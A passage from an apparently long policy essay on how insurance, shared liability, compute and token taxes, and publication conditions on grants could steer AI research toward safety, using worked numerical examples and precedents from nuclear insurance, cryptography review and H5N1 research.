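Such an insurer can also fund research that advances capability, without having to classify it as safety or capability work, because it only needs to forecast claims. P, the training method, adds 4 units of harm. If all of that harm arises at rivals, the laboratory pays nothing for it, but the industry's insurer receives claims on the rivals' policies. With damages at half of harm, P's net reduction of 1 unit of harm cuts total claims by 0.5. If faster capability did 12 units of harm instead of 4, P would raise claims by 3.5, and the insurer would refuse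 to fund it. The forecast would be hard to make, and it would leave out harm done by developers in other countries or above the policy limits. Still, this arrangement comes closer to the ideal charge on harm than a lawsuit against one laboratory can.

The result depends on who owns the insurer. Trout reports that nearly all the best examples of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, whose owners gain directly when losses fall. But the AI firms that own a mutual would also gain from better products. If they voted on the research budget, they might choose work like P over work like Q even when Q would prevent more claims. Outside insurers care only about claims, so under entanglement a pool of them may spend research money better than a mutual would.

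Trout expects insurers to fund more work on controlling untrustworthy systems and testing for dangerous abilities, but not speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' current products. Even the work he expects them to fund depends on the law. Under a negligence rule, an insurer with a monopoly might oppose research that raised the standard of care, since all its customers would then have to meet it.

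Pooling can also weaken each developer's incentive to reduce its own risk. If five members pay equal premiums, one that spends 2 to cut its expected claims by 5 gets back only 1. It would keep the whole saving only if premiums matched each member's risk.

### Making rivals cover the shortfall

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others must pay the rest. If there were five developers worth $100 billion each and one caused $300 billion in damage, it would lose everything it has and the other four would owe $50 billion apiece. If each developer had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing such damage, each would expect to pay $2 billion a year for its rivals' disasters, on top of $1 billion for its own.

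Shared liability changes what a developer does with a safety tool it has already invented. If the tool would halve the risk at all four rivals, giving it away saves the inventor $1 billion a year, whereas under ordinary liability it would save the inventor nothing. If the tool would also make the rivals' systems more powerful, the inventor has to consider the customers it might lose and the damages it would help pay for if the added power created new dangers. Friedman also expects developers to agree on common safety practices and outside audits, perhaps with an exemption from competition law.

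Shared liability covers a smaller fraction of the harm when the disaster is very large. All five developers together could pay only $500 billion of the $10 trillion in damages, so victims would still bear 95 percent of the harm.

A developer may be less careful if its rivals pay part of the damages it causes. Friedman therefore proposes that they pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own money, so that it has as much to lose as before. But he also considers making them pay sooner, because bankruptcy might transfer a developer's staff and models to less careful owners. If the rivals began to pay once damages passed $40 billion, the responsible company's expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $400 million, weakening its incentive to be careful. He would limit this effect by treating the rivals' money as a loan.

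He would set each company's share by a formula that might include compute, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Under such a formula, a laboratory that carried out Q would owe no less than before, and might owe slightly more because Q uses compute.

### What nuclear insurers did for safety

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 channelled the cost of an accident to the plant's operator, required the operator to carry insurance, and promised government money above that. Insurers pooled their capacity in what is now American Nuclear Insurers. The Act also capped liability at what *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes as the maximum insurance available to the industry. European countries use layers of cover. The Paris Convention provides for at least €700 million from private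 insurers, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

The American pool of nuclear insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout cites a 1981 study of its premiums, which found that the insurers seemed to expect one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. A government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

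But the pool already covered Three Mile Island when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979, and so did a form of shared residual liability. Since 1975, all operators have had to contribute after an accident if the damages exceed the first layer of insurance. Trout points out that they set up no effective system for policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident. This is a problem for Friedman's proposal because it suggests that companies may ignore their liability for a rare disaster until they have seen one, even if the law has already assigned them a share.

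After the accident, the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. They also formed a mutual that insures only members of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout credits this arrangement with a large improvement in safety. The arrangement was also backed by a regulator that could revoke licences, and the institute once forced out a company's top executives by passing information to that regulator. The mutual covers the owners' own losses, such as damage to the plant, so this case is weaker evidence about harm to outsiders.

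Most of this work spread good practice among plants that changed slowly. Car insurers are a better precedent for research. American insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and they tested cars long before the federal road safety agency did. Trout calls such cooperation the exception.

The cap on nuclear liability also acted as a subsidy, since operators didn't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. A similar cap of $20 billion would cut the $100 billion company's expected loss from $1 billion to $200 million. Trout accepts that a cap creates some moral hazard but thinks a high one does little harm, because operators probably stop adding precautions once the potential damage passes a certain level. That is plausible for a reactor, where the same cooling system prevents medium and large accidents, but less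 so for AI if preventing the worst disasters requires different research from preventing smaller ones.

### Setting premiums without a record of losses

No insurer has data on AI catastrophes. Trout's review of other disasters suggests that insurers cope fairly well with rare risks they have thought about and badly with those they haven't. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers $3 billion, yet cyber claims in the United States came to only about a third of premiums that year. By contrast, before September 2001 insurers included terrorism cover in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

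Even if insurers get the average premium right, they may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose criticism Trout discusses, expect insurers to base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Trout replies that this would at least discourage companies from deploying risky systems too widely. For the laboratory, a premium based on size would raise the cost of R, the larger training run, but give no discount for Q. A premium based on the safety-test score would be worse, because R raises that score the most.

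Insurers can avoid some of this by making precautions a condition of cover. Cyber insurers often require customers to use a second proof of identity as well as a password, and Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection. Such conditions create a market for methods that already work, but do less to encourage research into new ones. Insurers also face the same limits on verifying safety as a prize jury.

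### What insurers sold in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies, according to a Financial Times report cited in Fasken's *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage* (2025). *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet.

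In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard wording for much of the US market introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest, described in National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have one. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* noted in April 2026 that many AI losses still fell under ordinary policies.

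Cyber insurers, by contrast, added wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with $5 million of cover might include only $500,000 for AI. Some of these policies also exclude cases where one AI failure hits many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims from one developer's mistake.

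AI developers can buy little insurance against large harms. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. Before its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the filing quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

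The policies on sale may still improve safety a little. Hindustan Times reports that before covering a model, insurers often run simulations to see how likely it is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. But these are mostly errors that customers would notice anyway. Insurers are avoiding the large, linked losses, where developers have the least reason of their own to invest in research.

### The government as insurer of last resort

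*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers a fee for each large training run. A fair fee for a 1 percent chance of $10 trillion in damage is $100 billion, so a company worth $100 billion would have to abandon the run. If research cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, the fee would fall to $1 billion. Unlike ordinary liability, the fee reflects damage beyond what the company could pay, and it is due before any harm occurs.

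Someone has to estimate the risk before the government can set developers' fees. The government did this badly under Price-Anderson, which based nuclear plants' fees on their maximum power output and so gave operators no reward for running them carefully. Trout would instead survey experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, a method meant to make honesty the best strategy when most others are honest. To stop a developer from understating its risk, the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting its fee. Even honest answers may be wrong, however.

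Trout would also spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. If developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but if one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula suits research that helps everyone a little and that no developer would fund alone.

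Trout argues that officials would hardly need to vet the projects, because developers would support whatever lowered their fees most. Entanglement weakens this argument, because developers would also support research that improved their products. A method like P could attract all four developers and the largest public contribution. The government would then have to accept paying for some capability research or go back to judging which projects were really about safety.

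## Taxes on computing power

Trout's fee for large training runs depends on an estimate of how likely each run is to cause a disaster. Under a *compute tax*, the government charges developers for the computing power they use, or for a close proxy such as chips or electricity, regardless of the purpose. This requires no estimate of risk, and nobody has to decide whether a project counts as safety research or whether the finished system is safe.

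### What the tax could apply to

People use the name for several taxes that reach different activities.

| Tax on | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The operations that go into building a model | Running finished models |
| All data-centre compute | Training and running models, by chip-hours or electricity | Computers elsewhere, including abroad |
| Output tokens | The text that customers buy from a finished model | Training, and models a company runs for itself |

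A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and companies usually price language models by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for taxing tokens. The government would add a percentage to what final customers pay. The customer's country would collect the tax, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its data centres.

Token taxes are meant to replace the wage taxes that governments would lose if AI displaced workers. They are poorly suited to discouraging dangerous research, because the laboratory would pay no tax while it trained R, the larger training run, or afterwards if it used R only in-house.

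A badly designed tax on use could favour larger models. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger thezvi makes this criticism of a flat tax on each request to a language model. Suppose a job takes a small model 20 requests at 1 cent each, and a large model one request at 30 cents. A tax of 1 cent per request raises the small model's cost from 20 cents to 40 and the large model's from 30 to 31, so customers switch to the large model. A percentage tax would not have this effect, but thezvi would rather tax training, where the greatest danger seems to lie.

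### Why compute is easy to tax

Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses, and Gan cites work showing that these companies can distinguish training from running finished models. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that governments already employ tax auditors and companies employ tax accountants, whereas a safety regulator has to build its expertise from scratch. The US Congress can also pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation.

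Deciding which compute to tax is harder than measuring it. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht asks whether the tax would cover a chip that renders a video game, or a laptop running code. He expects a narrow definition to encourage relabelling and a broad one to tax everything with a processor. This is less of a problem for a tax on the largest training runs, since a high threshold would exclude games and laptops, though the tax might still cover some scientific supercomputers.

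Tokens are harder to audit than chips. A developer can split the same text into tokens in different ways, or generate hidden reasoning that the auditor never sees. Irwin and colleagues concede that auditors would currently need access to the inside of the model, because nobody has a reliable way to check the token count from outside.

### The tax applied to the three projects

Suppose the government charges 1.1 for each unit of compute. The laboratory pays 2.2 on P, the training method, and still earns 1.8. It would pay 6.6 on R and lose 0.6, so it drops R, and social value rises from 4 to 5. But the tax adds 3.3 to the cost of Q, the auditing tool, so Q would lose the laboratory 5.3 instead of 2.

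| Tax per unit of compute | Projects carried out | Revenue | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P, R | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | P, R | 7.2 | 4 |
| 1.1 | P | 2.2 | 5 |
| 2.1 | None | 0 | 0 |

The best rate depends on whether the government wants money or less risk. To raise revenue, it would choose a rate just below 1, because the laboratory would continue both projects and pay almost 8. To reduce risk, it would choose a rate just above 1 and collect little more than 2. A compute tax can therefore raise a lot of money without changing what research is done.

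The ideal charge on harm would differ between the projects, because each unit of compute adds about 1.17 units of harm in R but removes 0.5 in P and about 1.67 in Q. The compute tax charges them the same rate, and stops R without stopping P only because R earns 1 per unit of compute and P earns 2. To stop the version of R that earned 60 and caused 70 units of harm, the rate would have to exceed 10, but the laboratory gives up P at any rate above 2. Society would then get nothing, which is still better than losing 5 from P and that version of R together.

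Exempting safety research from the tax would again require labelling projects as safety research or not. The exemption would only return Q to its original loss of 2, so the laboratory still wouldn't do it, but describing R as safety research would save the laboratory 6.6. Faivre and Cen consider lowering the tax for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies might pass the test while changing little. In the example, R would have the best claim to the discount because it raises the safety-test score most.

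A refundable deposit might do better. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, suggest that developers could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set period. Suppose the deposit is 2 per unit of compute. The laboratory would deposit 12 for R, and would drop the project if it thought it had more than an even chance of losing the money. It would deposit 4 for P, and would go ahead unless it was certain to lose the money. Compute would determine only the size of the deposit, and the outcome would determine whether the developer lost it. However, a rare disaster may not happen until after the refund is due.

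### How competing developers respond to the price

A compute tax also changes how developers divide their remaining compute between safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete for a single prize. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit, uses an amount *X*ₛ for safety and an amount *X*ₚ for performance, and gets

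*p* = *B* *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* *X*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*)

- *p* is the performance of the developer's system. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance.
- *s* is its safety, measured as the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. If *s* is 9, the chance of avoiding disaster is 9 in 10.
- *A* and *B* are how productive compute is in safety and in performance.
- *α* and *β* are how quickly the two improve with compute. One percent more compute for safety raises *s* by about *α* percent, and one percent more for performance raises *p* by about *β* percent.
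- *θ* is how much performance harms safety. One percent more performance lowers *s* by about *θ* percent, or raises it if *θ* is negative.

A disaster destroys the prize and may also harm every developer. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

To see where this condition comes from, substitute the first equation into the second:

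*s* = (*A*/*B*^*θ*) *X*ₛ^*α* *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*)

Suppose a higher price leads each developer to multiply both uses of compute by the same fraction *c*. Safety is then multiplied by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Since *c* is less than 1, safety rises only if the exponent is negative, which means *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold for *θ* is 1. The table shows what happens when developers halve both uses of compute, if each developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

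| *θ* | Effect on the odds of avoiding disaster | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Multiplied by about 1.19 | 91.5% |
| 0.5 | Multiplied by about 0.84 | 88.3% |
| −0.5 | Multiplied by about 0.59 | 84.3% |

In the middle row, a tax makes disaster more likely even though performance harms safety, because halving the safety work adds more risk than halving the performance work removes.

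These figures illustrate the direction of the effect but not its full size, because developers would also change how they divide their compute. A developer whose system is already safer gains less from further safety work, so it would move some compute back to performance and lose part of the improvement. Jensen and colleagues checked their result by solving the full model by computer for many combinations of values, but did not prove it mathematically.

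Where capability helps safety, *θ* is negative, and a compute tax always makes systems less safe in this model. But *θ* probably differs between dangers, because capability helps with some and worsens others, so the same tax could increase one risk and reduce another. Nobody has measured *θ* for the worst dangers. Jensen and colleagues mention an experiment by Bai and others in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models grew, which suggests that cheaper compute might sometimes increase safety.

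The model also leaves out time. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses, so halving that compute slows research by about 29 percent. A tax could therefore give safety researchers more time even if it made developers no more careful.

### Cheaper compute for one developer

A government could also subsidise compute. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for one developer can bring the chance of disaster close to zero. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can focus on safety instead of performance. This assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it also values a more powerful system for its own sake, it may spend the discount on performance. The policy would also leave one company in control of the technology.

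Smaller discounts can make disaster more likely, because they may intensify the race without ending it. In one set of simulations with two developers, one was twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the subsidised developer paid half price. When *θ* was moderately high, subsidising the more productive developer worked best, because a larger lead reduced the pressure to cut corners. When *θ* was very high, subsidising neither was best.

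Subsidising the more cautious developer can backfire, because its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. The cautious developer would be less willing to cut corners if the rival received the money instead. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the cautious developer is reliably better when its rival believes safety is very easy to achieve and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the losers can cause one too, helping the cautious developer isn't always better, even when the developers' beliefs differ greatly.

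In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute alone does not look especially promising. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit is probably much better. The discount would then be an outcome-based instrument, so its success would depend on the quality of the audit.

### When equal compute causes unequal harm

The first developer to reach a new level of capability usually adds more danger per unit of compute than those who follow, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. Suppose R is the first model of its kind and adds 7 units of harm. A year later, a second laboratory uses the same 6 units of compute to build a similar model. This model earns 5 and adds only 1 unit of harm, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already get one. Its net value to society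 is 4, but a tax of 1.1 per unit of compute would total 6.6 and make it unprofitable.

One reply is to charge a rate that rises with the size of the training run, as thezvi recommends. Suppose the tax is 0.2 times the square of the compute used. The laboratory would pay 7.2 on R and drop it, but only 0.8 on P and 1.8 on Q, a smaller burden on those projects than the flat tax. However, the laboratory would have a reason to split R into two runs of 3 units each, because it would then pay 3.6 in total and keep a profit of 2.4. To prevent this, the tax office would have to add up all the training that goes into one model, including the earlier training of any model the developer builds on.

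A rising rate still doesn't distinguish the first developer from the second. The government could distinguish them by taxing only the compute beyond what went into the largest models already in use. But this would tax the leader and help its rivals catch up, and in Jensen's model safety tends to be lower when competitors are closely matched.

A tax may also be a poor fit for such a small industry. Carbon taxes are useful because officials couldn't inspect every car and boiler, but a regulator could examine each of the most advanced AI models before release. The case for a tax is stronger when officials can count chips but can't yet judge the models.

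### What happens when algorithms improve

A developer can reduce its tax bill by finding a method that needs less compute. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a company that halves the number of operations its model needs to code a website. A tax on operations would then raise half as much revenue for the same work.

The same problem weakens a tax meant to reduce risk. If the laboratory could carry out R with 3 units of compute instead of 6, it would pay 3.3 in tax, earn 2.7 after tax and still add 7 units of harm. The government could double the rate to 2.2, but if P had not become more efficient, the laboratory would lose 0.4 on P and drop it.

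A tax on computing power also encourages developers to look for methods that need less of it. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US restrictions on chip exports pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop models that need much less compute. They welcome this effect, because efficient methods reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. But a more efficient algorithm is a gain in capability, and other developers can use it once someone publishes it. A tax meant to slow capability research could therefore encourage the part of it that improves efficiency.

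Bornstein and Bedi prefer tradable allowances, under which the government limits total compute and companies buy and sell the right to use part of it. This controls the amount of compute more closely than a tax does. To reduce risk, though, the government would have to keep lowering the limit as each unit of compute became more productive.

### Moving the training abroad

Developers can train a model in one country and sell it in another. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that an American tax would send investment abroad and do little to slow AI worldwide. It names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as countries that already attract data centres or want to.

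In the example, the tax of 1.1 stops R only if the laboratory cannot move the training abroad. If moving costs 4, the laboratory still earns 2 on R. The harm is the same, and the government collects nothing from the project.

A token tax avoids this problem because it is charged where the customer is, but it does not cover training. Thezvi suggests that officials could check whether the developer of a model already in use paid the tax on training. A country with many customers could make that payment a condition of sale, wherever the training took place. Officials would need reliable records from foreign data centres, and they would still miss models that a company used only in-house abroad.

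Countries could also agree on a common tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of willing countries could begin without the rest, since a group is harder to pressure than a single state. They cite the United States' threat of tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, many of which American companies provide.

### Benefits that compute brings to other people

Albrecht objects to the tax even if nobody moves. A standard result in public finance is that governments should tax final goods rather than the inputs used to make them. A tax on compute raises the cost of everything that uses compute, including drug discovery and weather forecasting. Albrecht quotes the economists Korinek and Lockwood, who compare the tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

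This is a strong objection to taxing compute to raise revenue, but a weaker one to taxing it to reduce harm, since the standard result assumes that the input does no damage to outsiders. Albrecht therefore also argues that compute may do outsiders more good than harm. Chip makers may learn from experience and reduce costs for later buyers, and new uses of AI may lead to inventions that benefit other companies. If so, the government should perhaps subsidise compute. He doesn't press the point, because much of the learning may stay inside Nvidia and he distrusts arguments that rely on unmeasured effects on outsiders.

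The size of these benefits could still change the answer. If each unit of compute brought other people 0.4 of benefit, R would bring them 2.4, and its social value would rise from −1 to 1.4. The tax of 1.1 would then stop a project worth doing.

ITIF stresses that a tax would slow the productivity gains from AI, especially at small firms. Many of the benefits it describes come from using AI, so a tax limited to the largest training runs would reduce them less than a tax on all compute. But hospitals and forecasters might still end up paying more for models or waiting longer for better ones.

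### What people proposed in 2026

By mid-2026, AI taxes had become a serious subject in American politics, but few of the proposals were designed to steer research. Albrecht reports that former presidential candidate Andrew Yang was campaigning for a compute tax and that the economist Simon Johnson called it a sensible way to slow automation, but both were taking part in a debate about jobs.

Faivre and Cen describe several other proposals:

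- Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund.
- Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, financed by technology firms, for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax, with attention to the energy that data centres use.
- Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

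Virginia's tax comes closest to a tax on all compute because it applies to electricity, which powers both training and customer services. Its rate does not depend on how dangerous a model is.

Company leaders also focused on sharing the gains from AI. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in June that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. Faivre and Cen report that OpenAI revived Sam Altman's idea of a fund to distribute gains from owning AI capital. Under either proposal, a company would have little reason to choose Q over R.

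### Whether a chip tax should pay for safety research

A tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, would come closer to steering research if governments spent the money on safety research. The economist Charles Jones asks whether they should do this at the end of his slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), and Stanford GSB (2026) mentions the idea in an article about his work. Jones has not set out a detailed proposal, but he has estimated how much such spending might be worth.

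In his model, the best ratio of spending on safety to spending on consumption is the product of three numbers: how effective the spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives relative to a year's consumption. Jones gives a cautious example in which 1 percent more spending reduces the risk by 0.01 percent of its size, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption:

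0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

This would justify spending about 1.8 percent of national income on reducing the risk, even if people cared nothing for future generations. The estimate is very uncertain. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income but was zero in about a third of the runs.

Entanglement affects how well safety spending works. An approximate calculation shows that, in Jones's main case, the best amount of safety spending falls to zero if the spending is only a fifth as effective as he assumes. Research that reduces some dangers but speeds up others could easily be that much less effective. The revenue should therefore go to safety work that does little to advance capabilities.

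A modest tax might raise enough to fund safety research. Korinek told the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax would raise only a little money, but he was discussing the cost of supporting displaced workers, which is much higher than the cost of safety research. If developers spend 100 times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe, a 1 percent tax on capability spending would raise enough to double safety spending.

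In the example, the tax and the grant work better together than either does alone. At a rate of 1.1, the laboratory drops R and pays 2.2 on P. The government can use that money to cover the loss of 2 on Q, if it exempts Q from the tax or refunds the tax on Q. Society then gets P and Q, with the full social value of 8. The government still has to identify Q, perhaps by testing whether the auditing tool finds planted faults, but it no longer has to decide what kind of research P and R are. At a rate of 0.9, the tax would raise more than three times the amount needed to fund Q, but the laboratory would still carry out R, and social value would be only 7.

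## Research grants with conditions on publication

A tax can fund Q, the auditing tool, but whoever spends the money still has to decide who may read the results. That decision is harder for P, the training method, because publishing it would spread its capability gain along with its safety gain. A funder can attach conditions to a grant that limit what the researchers publish, when they publish it, or who may read it. The funder can then pay for entangled work while trying to keep the capability part from reaching other laboratories.

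### What a funder can require

| Condition | What happens to a finished result | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | A panel reads it first and may ask for changes | Work whose risks nobody could judge at the start |
| Delay | The authors publish after a set period | Faults that developers can repair in the meantime |
| Partial release | The authors publish the findings but hold back some details, such as code | Results whose capability part comes away cleanly |
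| Vetted sharing | Approved groups see everything, and the public sees a summary or nothing | Tools that only a few inspectors need |
| Full secrecy | Only the funder and the researchers see it | Results that would mainly help attackers |

Computer security researchers routinely delay publication. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a fault before publishing the details. This works because repairing a fault removes most of its danger. A faster way to train models is just as useful to rivals after 90 days, so a delay only holds them back for that long, and it also delays the safety benefit.

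### Publication and the three projects

P removes 5 units of outside harm and adds 4 by speeding up capability progress, while Q removes 5. Suppose half of each effect occurs in other laboratories after they read the published result.

| Rule | Change in harm from P | Change in harm from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | −1 | −5 |
| Keep everything secret | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Publish everything except P's capability part | −3 | −5 |

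Full secrecy makes both projects less useful. The loss is largest for Q, because other laboratories would have used the tool and nobody would have used it to build a stronger model. Q also costs the laboratory 2, so its social value falls from 3 to 0.5.

Sharing everything with vetted groups has mixed results. If those groups account for 60 percent of the safety benefit outside the laboratory but only 25 percent of the capability gain, P improves from −1 to −1.5, while Q worsens from −5 to −4.

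The last row of the table is the only one that improves on full publication for P without weakening Q, and it assumes that the researchers can cut P in two. Real cuts are less clean. Rivals may work out some of what the authors held back, and honest readers may find the safety part hard to use without it. If *f* is the share of the withheld capability gain that rivals recover, and *k* is the share of the outside safety benefit that the missing details destroy, the change in harm from P is

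−3 + 2*f* + 2.5*k*

If rivals recover half of the capability gain and the omission destroys 40 percent of the safety benefit, the result is −1, the same as publishing everything. A restriction on P is therefore worth having only if its safety content can be separated fairly well from its capability content. Entanglement is still a problem because the funder has to decide which parts of P are safety research, even though it no longer has to classify P as a whole.

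If faster capability did 6 units of harm instead of 4, secrecy would be the better rule for P, even if nobody could split it. P would add 0.5 units of harm if kept secret and 1 if published.

### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

American intelligence agencies had cryptography mostly to themselves until university researchers began to publish on it in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA) worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publishing, and the agency would reply promptly with any objections. A five-member committee would advise on disputes. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from nominees of the National Academy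 of Sciences.

Many authors sent their papers to the NSA, which seldom objected, and its objections were not binding. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle that described two fast ciphers, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside readers, and the programmer John Gilmore posted the paper on the internet.

The review system only gave advice, so it did little harm but could keep very little from spreading. More containment would probably not have been good. Published cryptography now protects bank payments and private messages, including those of the Americans whom the NSA was trying to defend. A reviewer in 1981 could clearly see the harm publication might do, but could hardly have foreseen benefits such as online shopping.

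### The rule that leaves American research open

In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to industrial development and proprietary research. Under the directive, the government should leave the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency should decide to classify the work before it awards the grant. The directive allows restrictions imposed by statute. Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive.

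A federal agency would therefore struggle to make panel approval of AI safety papers a grant condition under this policy, because the directive only allows the agency to classify P or leave P alone.

Private foundations can set their own terms, but US export rules exempt fundamental research only if the researchers are free to publish it. If they accept a sponsor's right to block a paper on security grounds, the university may need a licence before foreign students and staff can work with any controlled technology in the project. Many American universities refuse such terms for that reason, and university AI laboratories employ many foreign students.

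### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health partly funded the work. A list of the mutations could help health workers recognise a dangerous strain in poultry or help someone make one.

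In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials who needed those details would get them separately. But no system for doing this existed, officials could not quickly agree on who should qualify, and laws on exports and freedom of information restricted how the details could be shared. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to the journal. Both papers had appeared by late June.

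Partial release failed in this dispute even though it was fairly easy to say which details were dangerous. The people who would have used the safety findings needed the withheld details, and nobody had arranged in advance how they would get them. The review also came very late, after the experiments were finished, the journals had the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

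### American rules on dual-use biology

US rules then moved the review earlier. From 2012, funding agencies had to look for projects that combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The agency and the researchers would agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which could cover how and when to announce the results. If no plan reduced the risk enough, the agency could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to leave details out of their publications.

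A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order also calls for tougher grant terms, under which an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

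A penalty of that size gives institutions a strong reason to comply with a grant condition, at least if they depend on the money. But the condition has to be clear enough for a biologist to know when it applies, and the changes in 2025 left many unsure. Officials in biology could at least begin with a list of named pathogens. There is no comparable list for AI, where the sensitive part of a paper might be a choice of training data or a change to a few lines of code.

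### What AI safety funders require

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund supported by governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published its standard agreement for the grants it funds. None of the agreement's 30 clauses requires secrecy, a delay in publication or review before publication.

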